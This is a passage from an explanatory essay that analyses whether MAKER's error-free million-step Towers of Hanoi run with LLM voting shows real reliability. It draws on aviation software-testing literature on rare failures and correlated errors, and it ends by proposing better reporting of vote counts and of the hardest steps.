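| No limit | 100% | 35% |

Raising the required lead beyond three votes makes the run less likely to succeed, because almost all the remaining errors are on the misleading steps. As the required lead grows, the chance of success falls toward about 35%, the probability that the run contains no misleading steps.

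MAKER's perfect run is weak evidence against misleading steps. With a lead of three, the run was a little over twice as likely without misleading steps as with them. If the two cases seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of no misleading steps is now about 69%.

To have a 95% chance of success, a run of s steps needs an error rate per step, after voting, below about 0.05/s. That is one in 20 million for a million steps and one in 20 billion for a billion. A threshold theorem guarantees that added redundancy can keep lowering the error rate in proportion to 1/s, but redundancy can't lower it below an error floor. With a floor of one in a million, the chance of a perfect run is 95% at about 51,000 steps, 50% at about 690,000, and below 1% at five million.

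Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik nevertheless interpret MAKER as an example of the systems their theory describes, in which repeated checking brings errors down to a "near-zero error floor". They add that the resemblance is only structural, because MAKER repeats random samples and their theory relies on checks that never certify a wrong value. We can't tell from an error-free run of a million steps whether the floor is zero or one error in ten million steps, and the latter would ruin nearly every billion-step run.

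### What engineers learned about rare failures

Aircraft makers faced this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), consider a flight computer whose probability of failing on a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. A computer that just met this limit would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing. Seeing a single failure would take more than a million years on average with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

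Butler and Finelli show that a tester can't safely calculate how often two versions of a program will fail together from their individual failure rates, even though those rates are feasible to measure. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two given versions fail together about once in ten billion hours. But if the true rate of joint failure is once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably produce no joint failure. The tester would conclude that the versions are independent and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

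MAKER's calibration followed the same procedure, with a formula that calculated the rate of lost votes from the error rate of single samples.

Butler and Finelli note an exception for systems that act rarely but can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing, while one that receives one input a month would need 16 days. An agent that makes a few important decisions a month could benefit from this exception, but a long-running agent takes as long to test as to use. At one second per step, a billion sequential steps take more than 30 years. The steps of the Towers of Hanoi can be tested in parallel because the correct position at every step is known in advance, but in most tasks a step's input doesn't exist until the previous steps have finished.

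Even if run in parallel, fifty-nine perfect runs of a billion steps would cost roughly $200 million at MAKER's projected price per step. The tester also has to judge whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it, as Butler and Finelli note. A program can check a disk puzzle instantly, but a lawyer has to check a legal brief.

Faster computers have weakened the argument from testing time. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which revisits their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini agree that engineers can now simulate very extensive tests. They argue that other doubts then become more important, such as whether engineers can trust the test equipment and the *oracle*, which decides if each output is correct. Flawed answer keys have already made the oracle unreliable in some tests of coding agents.

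Littlewood and Strigini also describe two opposite responses to their work. Some engineers reject failure probabilities for design faults as a "temptation for self-delusion" and want better development practices instead. Others used the paper to defend certifying aircraft software without a measured failure rate, arguing that nobody could measure one. Littlewood and Strigini answer that choosing between sets of practices means asking which one makes accidents rarer, which is a question about probability. They also deny having set a universal limit on what engineers can demonstrate, since the limit depends on the system and on the evidence its designers can collect.

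A designer can supplement a test record with evidence from similar products that worked, mathematical proofs about the design, or a model that derives the system's reliability from that of its parts. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining these supports somewhat stronger claims, but not the orders-of-magnitude improvement that the most critical systems need. A proof covers a formal description of the system, and the real system may differ from it. Similarly, the mathematics of MAKER's voting formula is correct, but real samples may not behave as it assumes.

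Fixing each hard step as it appears also brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from a command-and-control system whose engineers repaired a fault after every failure. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of testing time, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units of testing, it was 1,054 units. Nearly twelve times as much testing had made the estimated time to the next failure less than four times as long. Frequent faults show up first, leaving many faults that each appear very rarely. An agent's designer who rewrites the prompt after each lost vote would probably see the same pattern.

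### How far the Towers of Hanoi can be stretched

In the legend about the puzzle, monks move 64 disks, which takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ moves. With MAKER's estimated error rate, the voting formula gives a 95% chance of a perfect solution if each answer must lead by only eight votes to be accepted. The strategy in MAKER's prompt works for any even number of disks, so neither the formula nor the prompt limits the length of a run.

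Such an extrapolation is more plausible for this puzzle than it would be for other tasks. Step 900 million would look much like step 900,000, apart from longer lists of disks. No information is lost between steps, and the strategy is known to be correct. Meyerson and colleagues call their assumption of equal error rates "reasonable because the steps were relatively uniform", but step 10,241 shows that even uniform steps can differ greatly in difficulty.

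Voting failed much sooner when another group tried a different puzzle. *LEAD* (2026) tested Checkers Jumping, in which a row of red and blue pieces has to swap ends by sliding and jumping. It used o4-mini with MAKER's single-step calls and three-vote lead. Runs failed at a puzzle size of 12, which in the usual version means 12 pieces of each colour and 168 moves, less than 1/6,000 the length of MAKER's solution. *LEAD* attributes the difference to error rates, which are low at every step of the Towers of Hanoi but vary sharply from step to step in Checkers Jumping. Its own method has the model predict several moves ahead and combines predictions made at different steps. This method succeeded in some of the runs where voting had failed.

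An error floor would produce this result, but so could too few votes on hard steps. Either way, voting that works on one puzzle of simple moves may not work on another, and the difference wasn't apparent from the length of the task.

### What would make a long run convincing

The votes are the most informative data from a long run. The outcome is a single yes or no, but MAKER's run also produced more than three million votes that show how close each step came to failing. Meyerson and colleagues published counts of steps with two wrong votes, and the same counts for three, four and five wrong votes would test the theorem's condition on joint failures. A description of the sampling method can't replace these counts. Patel and colleagues justify independence partly by giving each call a different random seed, but a new seed doesn't make a hard step any easier.

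A report should also describe the worst steps in detail, and finding them takes little extra sampling. On the 20-disk puzzle, an average error rate of 0.22% means that about 6,900 steps would have at least one wrong answer among their first three samples. Drawing 50 more samples on each of those steps would add about 11% to the cost of the run. It would expose nearly every step where the most common answer is wrong, because such a step rarely produces three right answers in a row. Meyerson and colleagues drew extra samples for step 10,241. Doing the same for the other steps with an early wrong answer would replace a guess about the error floor with a measurement, at least for that puzzle.

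Repeated runs would test whether the success rate is close to the predicted 98.9%. Researchers should report every full run they started, including failures, since one success in one attempt is stronger evidence of reliability than one success in five. Runs at several lengths would be better than repeated runs at one length. If researchers state the required lead and the expected number of close votes for a 22- or 24-disk puzzle before running it, a growing excess of close votes would reveal a problem long before the first error.

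Repeating the Towers of Hanoi experiment would not show whether a system can devise its own plan. Meyerson and colleagues expect that steps requiring ideas may carry "irreducible step-wise uncertainty", and their own test without a supplied plan covered only multiplication of numbers up to six digits. A stronger test would use a task with thousands of steps of different kinds, let the system work out the steps, and judge the result with a checker the system did not help write.
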